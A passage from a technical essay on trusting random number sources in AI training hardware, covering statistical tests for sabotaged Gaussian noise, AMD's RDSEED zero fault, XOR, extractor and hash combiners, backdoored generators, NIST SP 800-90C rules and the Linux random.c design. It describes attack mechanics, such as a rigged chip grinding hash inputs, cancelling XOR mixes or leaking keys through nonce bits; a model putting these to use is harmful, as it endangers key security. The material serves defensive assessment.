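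On sequences of a million bits, three of NIST's tests (frequency, runs and cumulative sums) detected every version of the attack, including the one responsible for the factor of 81, although the paper's abstract says that NIST's tests fail to detect it. Dahiya and colleagues showed these three tests missing the attack only for the two mildest versions, and only on inputs of up to about 100,000 bits. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for each of the three, so a tester could follow the recommendation and miss both versions. A change that affects few of the bits can pass the frequency test because a sequence of 100,000 bits fails only if its share of ones is at least about 0.4 percentage points away from 50%.

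The classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the mild versions either. Of the 374 images it had originally classified correctly, it got 363 right with the mildest lopsided noise and 369 with the mildest bunched noise. With the strongest lopsided noise it classified only 287 correctly, which an attentive owner might have noticed.

Tests on the finished bell curve did better with less data. The Shapiro-Wilk test compares the sorted samples with the values expected from a bell curve. A single run on 5,000 samples caught every lopsided version and all the bunched ones except the mildest, whose P-value of 0.045 was above the threshold of 0.01. When the researchers ran the test 1,000 times, that version failed more often than an unaltered generator would. They also ran five other tests 1,000 times each, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov, which finds the largest gap between the share of samples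 below each value and the share expected from a bell curve. With at most 10,000 samples per run, all six tests caught every altered version. One of them, the Lilliefors test, also failed the unaltered generator at 100,000 samples, so more data can also cause false alarms.

Noise pushed outward was generally the easiest to detect with the NIST suite and the hardest to detect with the bell-curve tests. Anyone who depends on Gaussian noise should therefore test both the bits and the finished numbers, using long samples and many repetitions. Dahiya and colleagues suggest about 100,000 samples for programs that use Gaussian noise. They also note that the NIST suite takes hours to run, which is too slow for continuous testing during training.

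Tests could catch this attack because it has to change the distribution of the noise to work. A saboteur who only wants to predict privacy noise can leave the distribution correct, and then neither kind of test would detect the sabotage.

### Zeros that AMD's processors reported as valid

A simple check in the right place can expose a serious fault. In *x86/amd*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list on October 16, Price (2025) reported that the RDSEED instruction on AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes returned zero while setting the carry flag to mark the number as valid. Under some conditions, this happened in more than 10% of the reads marked as valid. A working source should return zero about once in 65,536 reads for a 16-bit number, and about once in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit one.

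Price reproduced the fault reliably by loading the machine heavily. On every core, one thread called RDSEED continuously while another kept about 90% of the memory busy. Someone who tested the instruction on an idle machine might have seen nothing wrong.

A week later AMD (2025) published a bulletin confirming that the processor could report a failure as a success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form, and AMD rated it high severity. Until a fix arrived, the workarounds were to use the 64-bit form, treat every zero as a failure and try again, or hide RDSEED from software. AMD released new microcode for its EPYC 9005 server processors on October 28 and scheduled firmware for its other affected processors for November and December. Most of these fixes reach owners through the computer's manufacturer, so an assessor should check the installed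 version. Price first proposed switching RDSEED off on the affected chips. Linux adopted a fix by Price and Petkov (2025), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, that checks whether the processor has the repaired microcode.

Linux's own generator was probably never in danger. Donenfeld, who maintains it, replied to Price with a worst-case estimate. Even with no other entropy source, Linux would collect 768 bits from RDSEED before giving out its first random numbers. If 10% of those were missing, about 690 would remain, and it needs only 256. Programs that called RDSEED directly didn't have this margin.

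Donenfeld also raised a more troubling possibility about RDRAND, which seemed unaffected. Its numbers come from a generator inside the chip that uses a secret key, and if part of that key were "made of fixed zeros, we probably wouldn't notice", he wrote. The encryption could hide a fault in RDRAND's output that was obvious in RDSEED's, as it hid the fixed bits in Becker's Trojan.

### What raw access and an open design would add

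An owner who could read the raw noise could compare its bias with the vendor's model, then heat the chip or vary its voltage and see whether the noise changed as the model predicted. Raw bits that stayed perfectly balanced throughout would be suspicious. To pass these tests, a saboteur would have to imitate a physical process as well as produce random-looking bits. Passing still wouldn't prove that the generator had not been subverted, because the suspect chip also delivers the raw samples and could supply false ones.

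In a presentation on the draft standard, Kelsey said that a device should ideally have a defined way to give testers access to its raw noise. NIST's final version requires this access during validation if the chip conditions its noise, but lets the vendor disable it afterward. Vendors have a security reason to disable it, since anyone who reads the samples used to make a key may be able to reconstruct it. But if the interface stays open, NIST requires that samples leaving through it not also go into the chip's normal output. A vendor could therefore give owners raw samples for testing without exposing the ones used to make keys, so security alone is not a convincing reason to refuse.

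Inspecting the design can show whether the noise reaches the output at all, which no test of the output can do. A reviewer with the design files can trace the path from the noise circuit through the conditioner to the generator, and look for a stored key or a counter that shouldn't be there. The OpenTitan project, for example, publishes designs for security chips. Its *Theory of Operation* describes four health tests on the raw noise and explains how firmware can feed its own values into the conditioner, so a tester can check that stage with known inputs.

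Most buyers of AI hardware don't have the chip's design files. Software that searches chip designs for hidden logic, including newer tools built on AI models, needs those files or at least a circuit map reconstructed from photographs of the chip. Such tools could make a review faster and cheaper for the vendor, or for an auditor the vendor gives access to, but they offer little to a customer who has only the finished chip. A clean result would also cover only the files, not the transistors the factory made or any later microcode.

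A buyer of a closed design can still ask for the laboratory's raw data, an interface to the noise source and an independent review of the design files. A refusal doesn't prove subversion, since honest vendors refuse too, but it means the buyer can test only the generator's output.

### What to conclude from a pass or a failure

How much a test result should change an assessor's mind depends on how differently good and bad chips perform. Suppose an assessor thinks, before testing, that a chip has a 5% chance of an accidental fault and a 1% chance of containing an encrypted counter. Suppose a sound generator passes the tests 99% of the time, a faulty one 0.1% of the time, and an encrypted counter 99% of the time. If the chip passes, the chance of an accidental fault falls from 5% to about one in 19,000. The chance of an encrypted counter stays at about 1%, because a chip containing one is as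 likely to pass as a sound chip.

A failure that recurs on fresh data is a good reason to stop using the source, whatever the cause. A pass rules out many accidents and some crude tampering, but it is not evidence against a deliberate backdoor, so the assessor should keep the access level they assumed before the test.

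## Combining several sources

Passing a test does not prove that a chip is sound, so a buyer needs a seed that stays unpredictable even if the chip is rigged. Mixing in another source can provide such a seed at access level 1, where the adversary can predict the chip's numbers, but the chip has no access to the other sources and the mixing software is trustworthy. The simplest way to combine sources is XOR, and a short calculation shows the conditions under which it works.

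### Why XOR works

Call the suspect chip's n-bit value X and the second source's value U. Suppose that U is uniform, meaning that each of the 2^n possible values is equally likely, and that it is independent of X. The owner computes Z = X ⊕ U. If the chip returned a particular value x, then Z equals a given value z only when U equals z ⊕ x. That is one value out of 2^n, so

P[Z = z | X = x] = P[U = z ⊕ x] = 2^−n

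The answer is the same for every x and every z. So Z is uniform no matter how the chip's maker chose X, and knowing X doesn't help anyone guess Z.

Suppose the chip always returns the two bits 10. The second source returns 00, 01, 10 or 11 with equal probability, so the combined results are 10, 11, 00 and 01, respectively, and are also equally likely. If the chip always returned 11, the same four results would appear in a different order.

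The owner doesn't need to know which source is good, because the calculation also works with X and U swapped. It also covers any number of bad sources. If nine sources out of ten are rigged, their XOR is just another X. The proof assumes nothing about the adversary's computing power, so the guarantee is stronger than that of a practical cipher such as AES.

If U is biased, Z may be too. XORing the output of Google's NIST-certified noise source with a constant that the chip's maker knows either leaves the bias unchanged or reverses it, so the maker can still guess each bit correctly about 59% of the time. But Z has at least as much min-entropy as U, because the formula shows that if no value of U has a probability above 2^−k, no value of Z does either.

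It is just as important that the sources are independent. If the second source always returns the same value as the chip, Z is always 00, even though each source looks uniform by itself. This can happen by accident, for example when two software generators take their seeds from the same clock. It can also be deliberate, if the chip can read the other source before returning its own value.

If Z will be used as a key, U must also be secret, because anyone who knows both inputs can compute Z. A public random value is enough for shuffling training data.

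Finally, each use needs a fresh U. If the owner computes Z₁ = X₁ ⊕ U and Z₂ = X₂ ⊕ U with the same U, then

Z₁ ⊕ Z₂ = X₁ ⊕ X₂

The chip's maker knows the right-hand side. If a server sends Z₁ over the network unencrypted and keeps Z₂ as a key, the maker can calculate the key.

### Independence guaranteed by distance

Bennett and Smolin (2002), in *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons*, looked for a physical guarantee that sources could not influence each other. A random beacon broadcasts digits that nobody should know beforehand and everybody knows afterward, but its operator or hardware supplier could secretly replace them with predictable ones. Bennett and Smolin proposed XORing the outputs of several beacons, synchronised and placed far enough apart that light from one cannot reach another before it emits its own digit. The XOR is then random as long as at least one beacon is honest.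 Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres, so two beacons that far apart would have to emit corresponding digits less than 10 milliseconds apart.

If a dishonest beacon receives the others' digits before sending its own, it can set the XOR to any value. As a fallback, Bennett and Smolin take digits from the beacons in turn. With five beacons, two of them dishonest, three-fifths of the digits stay unpredictable whatever the timing, whereas the XOR could be entirely predictable.

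Few training servers could use relativity in this way, and beacon digits are public, so they cannot be used to make keys. But the proposal shows how strong an assumption independence is. Inside one server, an owner has to ensure independence through the wiring and by controlling what each device can read.

### Turning biased noise into uniform bits

An owner could reduce the bias of an honest noise source by XORing several of its samples. With two samples from the Google source, the more likely value comes up 51.6% of the time, and with four, 50.05%. If the samples are independent, XORing 52 of them brings the difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1 below 2^−128. Those 52 samples contain nearly 40 bits of min-entropy, but the owner gets only one bit from them, so a 256-bit key would need 13,312 samples.

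An extractor does this far more efficiently. It turns a weak source, which has some min-entropy but may be very unevenly distributed, into bits within a small distance ε of uniform. No test, however much computing power it uses, can then tell the output from uniform bits with an advantage greater than ε.

A seeded extractor also takes a uniform random value called a seed. This seed selects a function and, unlike a generator's seed, can be public. In a simple version, the seed specifies a random set of input positions for each output bit, and the extractor XORs the bits in those positions. For example, if the input is 1011 and the seed specifies positions 1 and 3 for the first output bit and positions 2 and 3 for the second, the output is 01.

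Two different inputs must differ in at least one position. Each output bit is as likely as not to agree for the two inputs, so all m output bits agree with probability 2^−m. A family of functions with this property is called universal, and the leftover hash lemma says how much such a family can extract. If the source has k bits of min-entropy, the m output bits are within

ε = ½ × √(2^(m−k))

of uniform, even for someone who knows the seed. Solving for m gives

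m = k − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

With 512 bits of min-entropy and ε = 2^−128, m is 512 − 256 + 2 = 258, so about half the min-entropy is lost.

The proof bounds the probability that two outputs are equal. Two independent samples from the source are equal with probability at most 2^−k. If they differ, their outputs still agree with probability at most 2^−m. The outputs therefore agree with probability at most 2^−m + 2^−k, compared with 2^−m for uniform outputs. A distribution with so small an excess must be close to uniform. Converting the excess into a distance takes a square root, so each halving of ε requires k − m to grow by two bits.

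The Google source would need 672 samples to supply 512 bits of min-entropy, about a twentieth of what plain XOR required for a key of similar length. The owner can include the suspect chip by concatenating its value with the honest samples and applying the extractor to the whole string. Even for someone who knows the chip's value, the string has at least as much min-entropy as the honest source.

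The same seed can be reused for many extractions, though the errors add up. A million uses with an error of 2^−128 each give a total error of about 2^−108. But the seed has to be independent of the sources. A vendor who knew the seed while designing a noise circuit could build a source that always made the extractor's first output bit 0.

### Why one weak source is not enough without a seed

No fixed function can replace the seeded family for every weak source. Any function from n bits to one bit gives the same output, say 0, for at least half of the 2^n inputs. A source that picks uniformly from those inputs has at least n − 1 bits of min-entropy, almost the maximum, yet the function always returns 0. For example, the XOR of two bits is always 0 for a source that returns 00 or 11 with equal probability.

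Two independent weak sources avoid this problem. To make the output constant, a bad source would need to return only values that give the same answer when combined with every value the other source might return. A well-chosen function has no large sets of inputs for which that happens. The classic choice is the inner product, which multiplies two strings bit by bit and XORs the results. For 1011 and 1101, the products are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is 0.

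The inner product works if each source's entropy rate, its min-entropy divided by its length, is above one half. It can fail at exactly one half. If the second half of one source's string is always zeros and the first half of the other's is always zeros, the inner product is always 0, however random the remaining bits are.

For decades, the best constructions with errors small enough for cryptography stayed close to that limit. Li (2026) recounts in *Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy Rate* that Bourgain lowered the required entropy rate to slightly below one half in 2005 and Lewko later brought it close to one third. Other constructions needed much less entropy, but their error shrank too slowly for cryptographic use.

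Li's November 2026 paper removes the limit for any constant rate, even one hundredth. The extractor's error shrinks exponentially with the length of the input. If each source has k bits of min-entropy, the output has nearly 2k bits, less an allowance for the error, so the extractor recovers almost all the randomness in both sources. Doron and Goodman independently found extractors that work at even lower entropy but have a larger error.

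This settles a major theoretical question but does not give engineers a ready-made combiner. The theorem applies to inputs above some minimum length but does not specify that length or several of the constants. The inner product could already combine the outputs of two circuits as good as Google's, at a rate of 0.76.

Two-source extractors also need min-entropy from both sources, which is a more basic drawback for a buyer who suspects one of the chips. A rigged chip has no min-entropy from its maker's point of view. If it always returned zeros, the inner product would be 0 whatever the honest source returned. The buyer should instead apply the extractor to two sources believed honest, then XOR the suspect chip's value into the result.

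### Hashing as a combiner

Most real systems combine sources with a cryptographic hash. The software joins the outputs of all the sources end to end, marking the length of each so that the boundaries are clear, and hashes the whole string. SHA-256, a standard hash, always produces 256 bits.

Cryptographers usually analyse this by treating the hash as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns an independent, uniformly random output for each new input and the same output when an input repeats. An adversary learns nothing from the output without trying the exact input. If the combined input has k bits of min-entropy, an adversary who tries q inputs finds the right one with probability at most q/2^k. For k = 256 and q = 2^100, this bound is 2^−156.

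The assumption removes the need for a seed and avoids the entropy loss of the leftover hash lemma. An input with 256 bits of min-entropy, or 336 samples from the Google source, is enough for a 256-bit result that resists any feasible attack. NIST counts the output as having full entropy only if the input has at least 64 bits more min-entropy than the output's length, which would take 420 samples. The extractor needed 672 samples, but its guarantee holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

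No real hash is a random oracle. SHA-256 is a fixed public function, so, as with any fixed function, there are weak sources for which its first output bit is always 0. Using it to combine sources therefore assumes that no source in the system is arranged that way. This assumption is reasonable for natural noise. At level 1, a rigged chip cannot arrange its output that way either, because the hash also depends on a value the chip cannot see.

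When a hash combines beacons that cannot influence each other, a dishonest operator with enormous computing power could search for one value to broadcast every time that biases the first bit of the hash towards 0. If the hash behaves like a random function, this bias is small for long values, because about half of the honest beacon's possible values still give a first bit of 1 whatever the operator broadcasts. With 8-bit values, the operator's best choice would typically lower the frequency of 1s from 50% to about 41%. With 256-bit values, it would change the frequency by only about 2^−125. Bennett and Smolin mistakenly argued that the search could make the bit almost always 0, giving XOR a theoretical advantage over hashing. They also concluded, correctly, that hashing is no better and no worse than XOR for such beacons against an operator with realistic computing power.

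A hash could still have a weakness that its designer knew about. *Backdoored Hash Functions* (Fischlin, Janson and Mazaheri, 2018) studies this possibility and ways to protect HMAC and HKDF, two standard constructions built from hashes. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but named no algorithms, so the public cannot tell from the statement whether hash functions are affected.

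| Combiner | What it assumes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | One source is uniform, secret and independent of the rest | Almost no computing; each source supplies as many bits as the result | It keeps the honest source's bias, and a source that sees the others can cancel them |
| Seeded extractor | One source has enough min-entropy, and the seed is independent of every source | A seed, and 672 samples for 258 bits | A designer who knows the seed in advance can defeat it |
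| Two-source extractor | Two independent sources both have min-entropy | Two honest sources instead of one and a seed | It guarantees nothing if either source is rigged |
| Hash | The hash acts like a random oracle for these sources | One hash computation, and 336 to 420 samples for 256 bits | A weakness in the hash can undermine it |

All four take negligible computation on a training server that needs a seed only occasionally. Hashing is the sensible default because it tolerates biased sources and needs no seed of its own. An owner who worries about the hash could apply a seeded extractor to the honest source and XOR the result with the hash of the other sources, as long as the samples fed to the extractor do not also go into the hash.

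### When both generators have backdoors

The cases so far assume that at least one source supplies noise that hasn't been tampered with. A buyer might instead have generators from two vendors, see only their final outputs, and suspect that both contain a kleptographic backdoor like the one in Dual EC.

Dodis and colleagues first studied whether processing the output of one such generator could make its backdoor useless. They call the processing function an immuniser. A hash that the saboteur knows in advance fails as an immuniser, because the generator can leak its encrypted internal state through the hashed outputs, one bit at a time.

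Their remedy is a salt, a random value that the owner picks after the saboteur has finished the design and hashes together with each output. In the random oracle model, this works even if the saboteur later learns the salt. The proof relies on the requirement that the generator's outputs look random to everyone else. If the saboteur could guess an output in advance, outputs would often repeat from one honestly seeded run to another, and outsiders would notice. Since the saboteur can't guess an output, they learn nothing from its salted hash.

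Encrypting a suspect generator's output does not protect it from a saboteur who learns the key, since the saboteur can decrypt it. Encryption does work if the owner keeps the key secret, but then the owner already has a secret random value and needs the generator only to stretch it.

*Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin, 2023) asks whether a second generator could replace the salt. In its model, a saboteur designs a generator and keeps a secret key to it. The owner runs two copies, each from a separate random starting state that the saboteur does not know. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell either stream from true randomness. A combiner with no memory takes only the two outputs at each step and returns a single value. It succeeds if the stream of combined values looks random even to the saboteur.

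XOR fails this test. Suppose each generator returns only 4-bit strings with an even number of 1s. If one returns 0110 and the other returns 1010, the XOR is 1100, which also has an even number of 1s. The same is true for any two such strings. A uniformly random 4-bit string has an even number of 1s only half the time, so the saboteur can tell the combined stream from true randomness after a few outputs.

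Anyone could spot even strings, but Ball and colleagues hid a similar pattern with public-key encryption. Each generator returns encryptions of 0, which look random without the key. The encryption scheme is unusual because the XOR of two encryptions of 0 typically decrypts to 0 as well. When the saboteur decrypts the combined value, the result is 0 at least two-thirds of the time, compared with at most half the time for a truly random value. The attack relies on a standard kind of hardness assumption, that random noise makes certain linear equations infeasible to solve. Distinguishing the combined output from randomness in this way is less than predicting it, but it is enough to break the guarantee.

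This is consistent with the XOR proof, which assumes that one value is uniform given everything the adversary knows. Here neither value is uniform to the holder of the key, because both contain the same hidden pattern even though the generators start from independent random states. If properly conditioned noise replaced either generator, the pattern would disappear from the XOR and the proof would apply again.

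One earlier proposal for a simple combiner kept a single bit from each generator's output and placed these bits side by side. Ball and colleagues point out that a version of Dual EC that released its normal output one bit at a time would defeat this combiner, however many generators the owner added. The saboteur would wait longer to collect each full output.

Hashing the two outputs together works in the random oracle model. A single generator can beat a fixed hash because it can calculate what the hash will return and choose its output accordingly. With two generators, neither can calculate the hash without the other's output. Ball and colleagues proved that the method remains safe even if the saboteur spends unlimited time studying the hash before designing the generators.

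They also considered two saboteurs who design their generators separately and share their keys afterward, as might happen with generators from rival American and Chinese standards bodies. The hash still works in this case, but it is an open question whether XOR does, though they conjecture that it fails.

The weakness of the positive result is again that it assumes an idealised hash. Ball and colleagues showed that, for all ordinary cryptographic hashes and most other natural choices of combiner, the usual method of proof cannot derive security from any standard, testable assumption. Their result is not evidence of an attack, and hashing remains the better choice for two suspect generators because the known alternative has a proven flaw.

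### What NIST permits

A buyer who needs a NIST-validated product cannot combine sources freely. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), the standard known as SP 800-90C, allows only validated entropy sources to count toward the entropy that a generator needs. An unvalidated source may provide uncredited input, either through a personalisation string, which is an extra input when the generator starts, or through additional input later.

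To start a generator with a security strength of 256 bits, for instance, validated sources must supply at least 384 bits of min-entropy. Adding 1,000 unpredictable bits from an unvalidated device does not change the official total, but it can greatly increase the actual protection. If the validated chip is rigged and the buyer's device is not, those 1,000 bits may be the only input the chip's maker cannot predict. Barker and colleagues call it good practice to include extra entropy when it is available.

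Most of the approved generators process the extra input cryptographically together with their other inputs, according to *(Current) Limitations on SP 800-90C External Conditioners*, Hill's slides for a cryptography conference in April 2026 (Hill, 2026). One variant of CTR_DRBG, a generator based on a block cipher, instead XORs the extra input directly into its internal state. Hill warns that this seems to give some attackers more control, so an assessor should check which variant a product uses.

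A system with two validated sources can still be vulnerable if one is subverted. SP 800-90C treats sources as independent if their security boundaries do not overlap, as when they are in separate modules. Two chips from the same suspect vendor would meet that definition. The standard also does not require every source to contribute to every seed. If one source has no entropy available, another may fill the whole request, so a compliant system with two sources could take a seed entirely from the suspect one.

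If one of two validated physical sources fails, the software must report the failure but is allowed to keep using the other. An owner who added the failed source as protection against the remaining one should treat that report as a reason to stop making keys.

The standard also uses XOR in its RBG3(XOR) construction, which combines conditioned output from validated physical sources with the output of an approved generator. If the physical sources fail undetected, the generator still provides its normal security strength. The designers had accidental faults in mind, but the construction also helps against a rigged noise circuit if the generator got its secret state from somewhere else.

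Hill argues that the rule on unvalidated sources can discourage good engineering. Certificates for the Intel and AMD RDSEED instructions cover only specific chips, so the same software may have a validated source on one machine and an unvalidated one on another. Vendors who want an easier validation often leave out reasonable sources. Hill instead proposes requesting 320 bits of entropy from each working validated source and a similar amount of data from each unvalidated one, feeding all of it into a hash-based generator, and taking out at most 256 bits before repeating the process.

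In the spring of 2026, NIST's validation programme proposed relaxing the rule for trees of generators on one computer, in which each generator seeds the ones below it. Software could concatenate the outputs of validated and unvalidated sources if it requested the full amount of entropy from every source and reported a failure whenever any source reported one. Only validated sources would be credited with entropy. For a buyer worried about subversion, this would be better than the basic rule because no source could be skipped, though a broken source would also stop the system.

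NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists November 20, 2026 as the publication date of D.T, the programme's guidance on interpreting SP 800-90C. The programme now accepts complete random bit generators for validation under D.T, according to NIST's *Entropy Validations*. An assessor should check a product against the final text of D.T rather than the spring proposal, and ask the vendor which sources contribute to each seed.

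## Protecting the mix from a source that can see the others

XOR protects a seed from a rigged chip only if the chip supplies its number without access to the other inputs. At access level 2, the chip can read them first. This lets a saboteur control the whole seed if the combiner is XOR, but only a few bits of it if the combiner is a good hash.

A chip that knows x, the XOR of all the honest inputs, can force any result t by returning x ⊕ t, much as the USB device cancelled a second source's bits. This takes a single step, however long t is.

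Other linear combiners have the same weakness. A function L is linear in this sense if L(a ⊕ b) = L(a) ⊕ L(b), so an attacker can compute the effect of one input separately from the rest and cancel it. Until 2022, Linux collected its entropy in a linear pool of 4,096 bits. Donenfeld showed that anyone who knew the pool's contents could choose inputs that set all of it to zero. An off-the-shelf equation solver found such inputs in a few seconds on a laptop.

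### Grinding against a hash

A cryptographic hash isn't linear, so a saboteur cannot solve for the input that gives a chosen result. Many engineers concluded from this that hashing in one more source, however bad, could never hurt. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who worked on the Dual EC attacks, disputed that conclusion in a February 2014 post on the cr.yp.to blog.

His example is a device that is sold as a source of secure randomness but spies on the computer's other sources. The owner hashes two honest values, x and y, with the device's value z. The device tries random candidates for z, computing the hash for each, and submits the first one whose hash begins with the bits 0000. On average, one candidate in 16 does so, so the device needs about 16 tries, even if x and y are perfectly random.

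This is called grinding. Each additional bit the source controls doubles the work, so q tries control only about log₂ q bits. The table is based on a chip that can make a billion tries a second, which is a high estimate for a circuit hidden in a noise source.

| Bits controlled | Average number of tries | Time at a billion tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 billionths of a second |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 thousandth of a second |
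| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 1.1 seconds |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 64 | About 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 256 | About 1.2 × 10^77 | About 4 × 10^60 years |

The chip has to fit all its tries between reading the other inputs and returning its number, and software would detect an 18-minute delay. The realistic range is therefore from a few bits to perhaps 20 or 30.

Several obvious repairs don't work. If the owner hashes the device's number before mixing it, or runs the final result through a generator, the device can include that step in each try. Checking that nobody altered x and y finds nothing, because the device only reads them. Testing the results could reveal an odd pattern, such as a long series of seeds beginning with 0000, but Bernstein points out that the device could instead aim for successive pieces of an encrypted counter, a pattern only the holder of the key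 could see.

### Where a few bits matter

If a fraction p of all possible results would suit the saboteur, then q tries produce one of them with probability at most q × p. For a 256-bit seed, the best single guess is right with probability 2^−256. If a malicious source gets 16 tries, this probability rises to at most 2^−252, which is still negligible.

Elliptic-curve keys have a similar margin. The best known general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer, and the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of possible keys. Fixing four bits leaves a sixteenth of the keys, so the attack takes a quarter as many steps, about 2^126.

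Some digital signatures have almost no margin. DSA and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, need a fresh secret number, called a nonce, for every signature. The two published parts of a signature, r and s, satisfy

s × k = h + r × a (mod n)

where k is the nonce, a is the signer's long-term secret key, h is a hash of the message and n is a public constant. An outsider has one equation and two unknowns. The next signature adds another equation but also another unknown nonce, so the outsider never catches up. If the saboteur has fixed the first four bits of every nonce, however, each signature gives away about four bits of information about a. By that count, 64 signatures hold enough to determine a 256-bit key, and Bernstein notes that known methods recover it quickly from a fairly small number. A busy server could produce that many signatures within seconds.

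EdDSA, a newer signature scheme that Bernstein helped design, calculates each nonce from the secret key and the message. It needs random numbers only once, to make the key.

The chip can also use the bits it controls to send messages. A chip that reads memory may find a server's long-term key, but it still needs a way to send the key out unnoticed. Choosing the lowest bit of each new public key takes two tries on average, and 256 such keys could carry an encrypted copy of a 256-bit secret while looking ordinary to everyone but the attacker.

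For training seeds, the danger depends on how rare the harmful seeds are. Grosse's harmful arrangement of initial weights occurs by chance about once in 10^29 seeds for a layer of 100 weights, so a million tries would raise the odds only to about one in 10^23. A seed used to split the data into training and test sets is more vulnerable. If one split in 1,000 made a model look much better than it is, a chip that made 1,000 tries would find such a split about 63% of the time. But to recognise the split, the chip would need some knowledge of the dataset and far more computation than a hash requires.

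### The dispute over RDRAND in Linux

The argument over Linux began before Bernstein's post. In 2013, after the Snowden documents appeared, Kyle Condon started a petition to remove Intel's RDRAND instruction from the kernel's random number generator. Linux Magazine's *Linus Says No Backdoor in Linux* reports that the petition closed with five signatures, but it drew a reply from Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development. Torvalds told the petitioners to read the code, learn about cryptography, then come back and admit they were wrong. He wrote that the kernel used RDRAND as one of many inputs, so even if the NSA had backdoored it, using it "actually improves the quality of the random numbers".

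That is nearly right at level 1. By the XOR proof, a predictable RDRAND does no harm, though it adds no protection against someone who can predict it. At level 2 it is wrong, because the kernel of that period XORed the processor's numbers into various inputs and outputs, and where an XOR comes last, a processor that can read the other operand can control the result. Hornby's simulated processor crippled /dev/urandom in this way despite the mixing.

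Mixing was still much better than relying on RDRAND alone, which would have let even a level 1 backdoor expose every key. According to Linux Magazine, Intel had asked for /dev/random to work that way, and Ts'o had refused.

### The 2022 redesign, line by line

Donenfeld removed the XORs in Linux 5.17 and 5.18. He also replaced the linear pool with BLAKE2s, a cryptographic hash that can take a secret key as well as a message and returns 256 bits. The kernel now produces a seed in five steps, where ‖ means joining strings end to end:

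τ = BLAKE2s(key = last_key, entropy₁ ‖ entropy₂ ‖ … ‖ entropyₙ)

κ₁ = BLAKE2s(key = τ, RDSEED ‖ 0)

κ₂ = BLAKE2s(key = τ, RDSEED ‖ 1)

last_key = κ₁

seed = κ₂

The first line hashes everything the kernel has collected since the previous seed, using a key from the previous round, so old entropy carries forward even if little new entropy has arrived.

The second and third lines combine τ with 256 bits from the processor's RDSEED instruction. If the processor has no RDSEED, the kernel uses RDRAND, or a clock counter if RDRAND is also unavailable. The final 0 or 1 makes the two results different, and nobody can feasibly calculate one from the other without τ.

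The fourth line replaces the old key with κ₁ for the next round, so someone who later steals the pool's contents cannot work backward to τ or to the seed the pool has just produced. The last line passes κ₂ to the ChaCha generator.

The design still works well if one source fails. If RDSEED always returns zeros, κ₂ is still unpredictable as long as τ is. If an attacker knows τ but RDSEED has not been subverted, κ₂ contains 256 fresh bits.

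Donenfeld wrote that a backdoor in the processor would now need a hash preimage, an input that produces a chosen output, and that finding one for BLAKE2s is considered infeasible. He concluded that passing RDSEED through the hash means it "always only ever contributes or does nothing, but never hurts". "Never hurts" is too strong if the processor can see τ, though it is accurate otherwise. Donenfeld is talking about full control of the seed, while Bernstein is talking about partial control. A saboteur needs a preimage to dictate all 256 bits, as in the last row of the table above, but can dictate four bits in 16 tries. Donenfeld's change therefore removed the full control that XOR had allowed but left partial control.

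Brown (2014), a member of an internet standards mailing list, had already made much the same distinction in *Malicious Entropy Attacks*. Brown objected that Bernstein had misstated the conventional wisdom, which was only that a hash of x, y and z is good if whoever chose z doesn't know x and y. But Brown accepted that Bernstein had found a real gap. The conventional wisdom perhaps ignored an adversary with two parts, one inside the machine that knows x and y and one outside that sees only network traffic.

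RDSEED is also poorly placed in the formula. It enters after τ, when the rest of the pool is already in memory, so a processor that reads that memory can choose its RDSEED value to suit the other inputs. A saboteur who wanted four chosen bits in each of κ₁ and κ₂ would need about 256 tries, because a single RDSEED value determines both.

The Linux setting CONFIG_RANDOM_TRUST_CPU controls only whether the kernel counts the processor's bits toward the entropy it needs before it starts issuing numbers. Turning it off makes the kernel wait for other sources, which helps at level 1, but the kernel still includes RDSEED's output in the formula, so the setting doesn't solve the problem here.

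The kernel's random.c file still follows this plan in 2026. The file, by Donenfeld, Mackall and Ts'o, opens with a comment that describes how the kernel hashes all its inputs into a single pool and uses the finished hash as the key of a stream cipher. Judging by their titles, the changes to the file in the Linux kernel's log between November 2025 and February 2026 were only housekeeping. One relevant difference from 2022 is that the kernel, once it has been running for a while, now reseeds every 60 seconds instead of about every five minutes.

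### Reading order and commitment

The easiest defense is to read the suspect source first, which only requires reordering some code. Kelsey suggested starting with 256 bits from RDRAND and then collecting from the other sources until the system is ready to make a seed. The processor returns its bits before the other inputs exist, so it can't adapt them to those inputs. This protects the mix even if it uses XOR.

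However, the later sources have to supply a lot of entropy. If they add only 10 bits, anyone who knows the earlier inputs can try all 1,024 possibilities. The owner also has to guess correctly which source is malicious, because the method fails if that source comes last. The method also fits poorly with a pool that never empties. Each time Linux reseeds, the processor supplies its number after other inputs have accumulated for a minute. Kelsey's order would require the kernel to take that number at the beginning of the minute and accept nothing from the processor at the end.

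Commitments stop a source from choosing its output after seeing the others. Kelsey gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who agree to hash their random numbers together. If Alice sees Bob's number before choosing hers, she can control one bit of the result by trying about two numbers. To prevent this, each first publishes a commitment, such as a hash of their number, and neither reveals the number until both commitments are published. Alice cannot change her number after seeing Bob's, because the new one would not match her commitment.

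The same procedure works for devices in a server room. Every source picks its value and sends a hash of it, and the sources send the values themselves only after the owner has received all the hashes. This adds a round of messages, and each source must be able to hash a value and store it. Each value also needs at least about 128 bits of min-entropy, or another source could work it out from its hash by trying every possibility. If the result will be a key, the values have to travel over private links.

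A saboteur who controls one source can still withhold its value after seeing the others, if they dislike the result it would produce. If the owner then carries on without that source, the saboteur has chosen between two results, which gives them one bit of influence over the outcome. If the owner instead keeps starting again with the same source, each refusal gives the saboteur another try. The owner should respond to a refusal by removing the source and finding out what happened.

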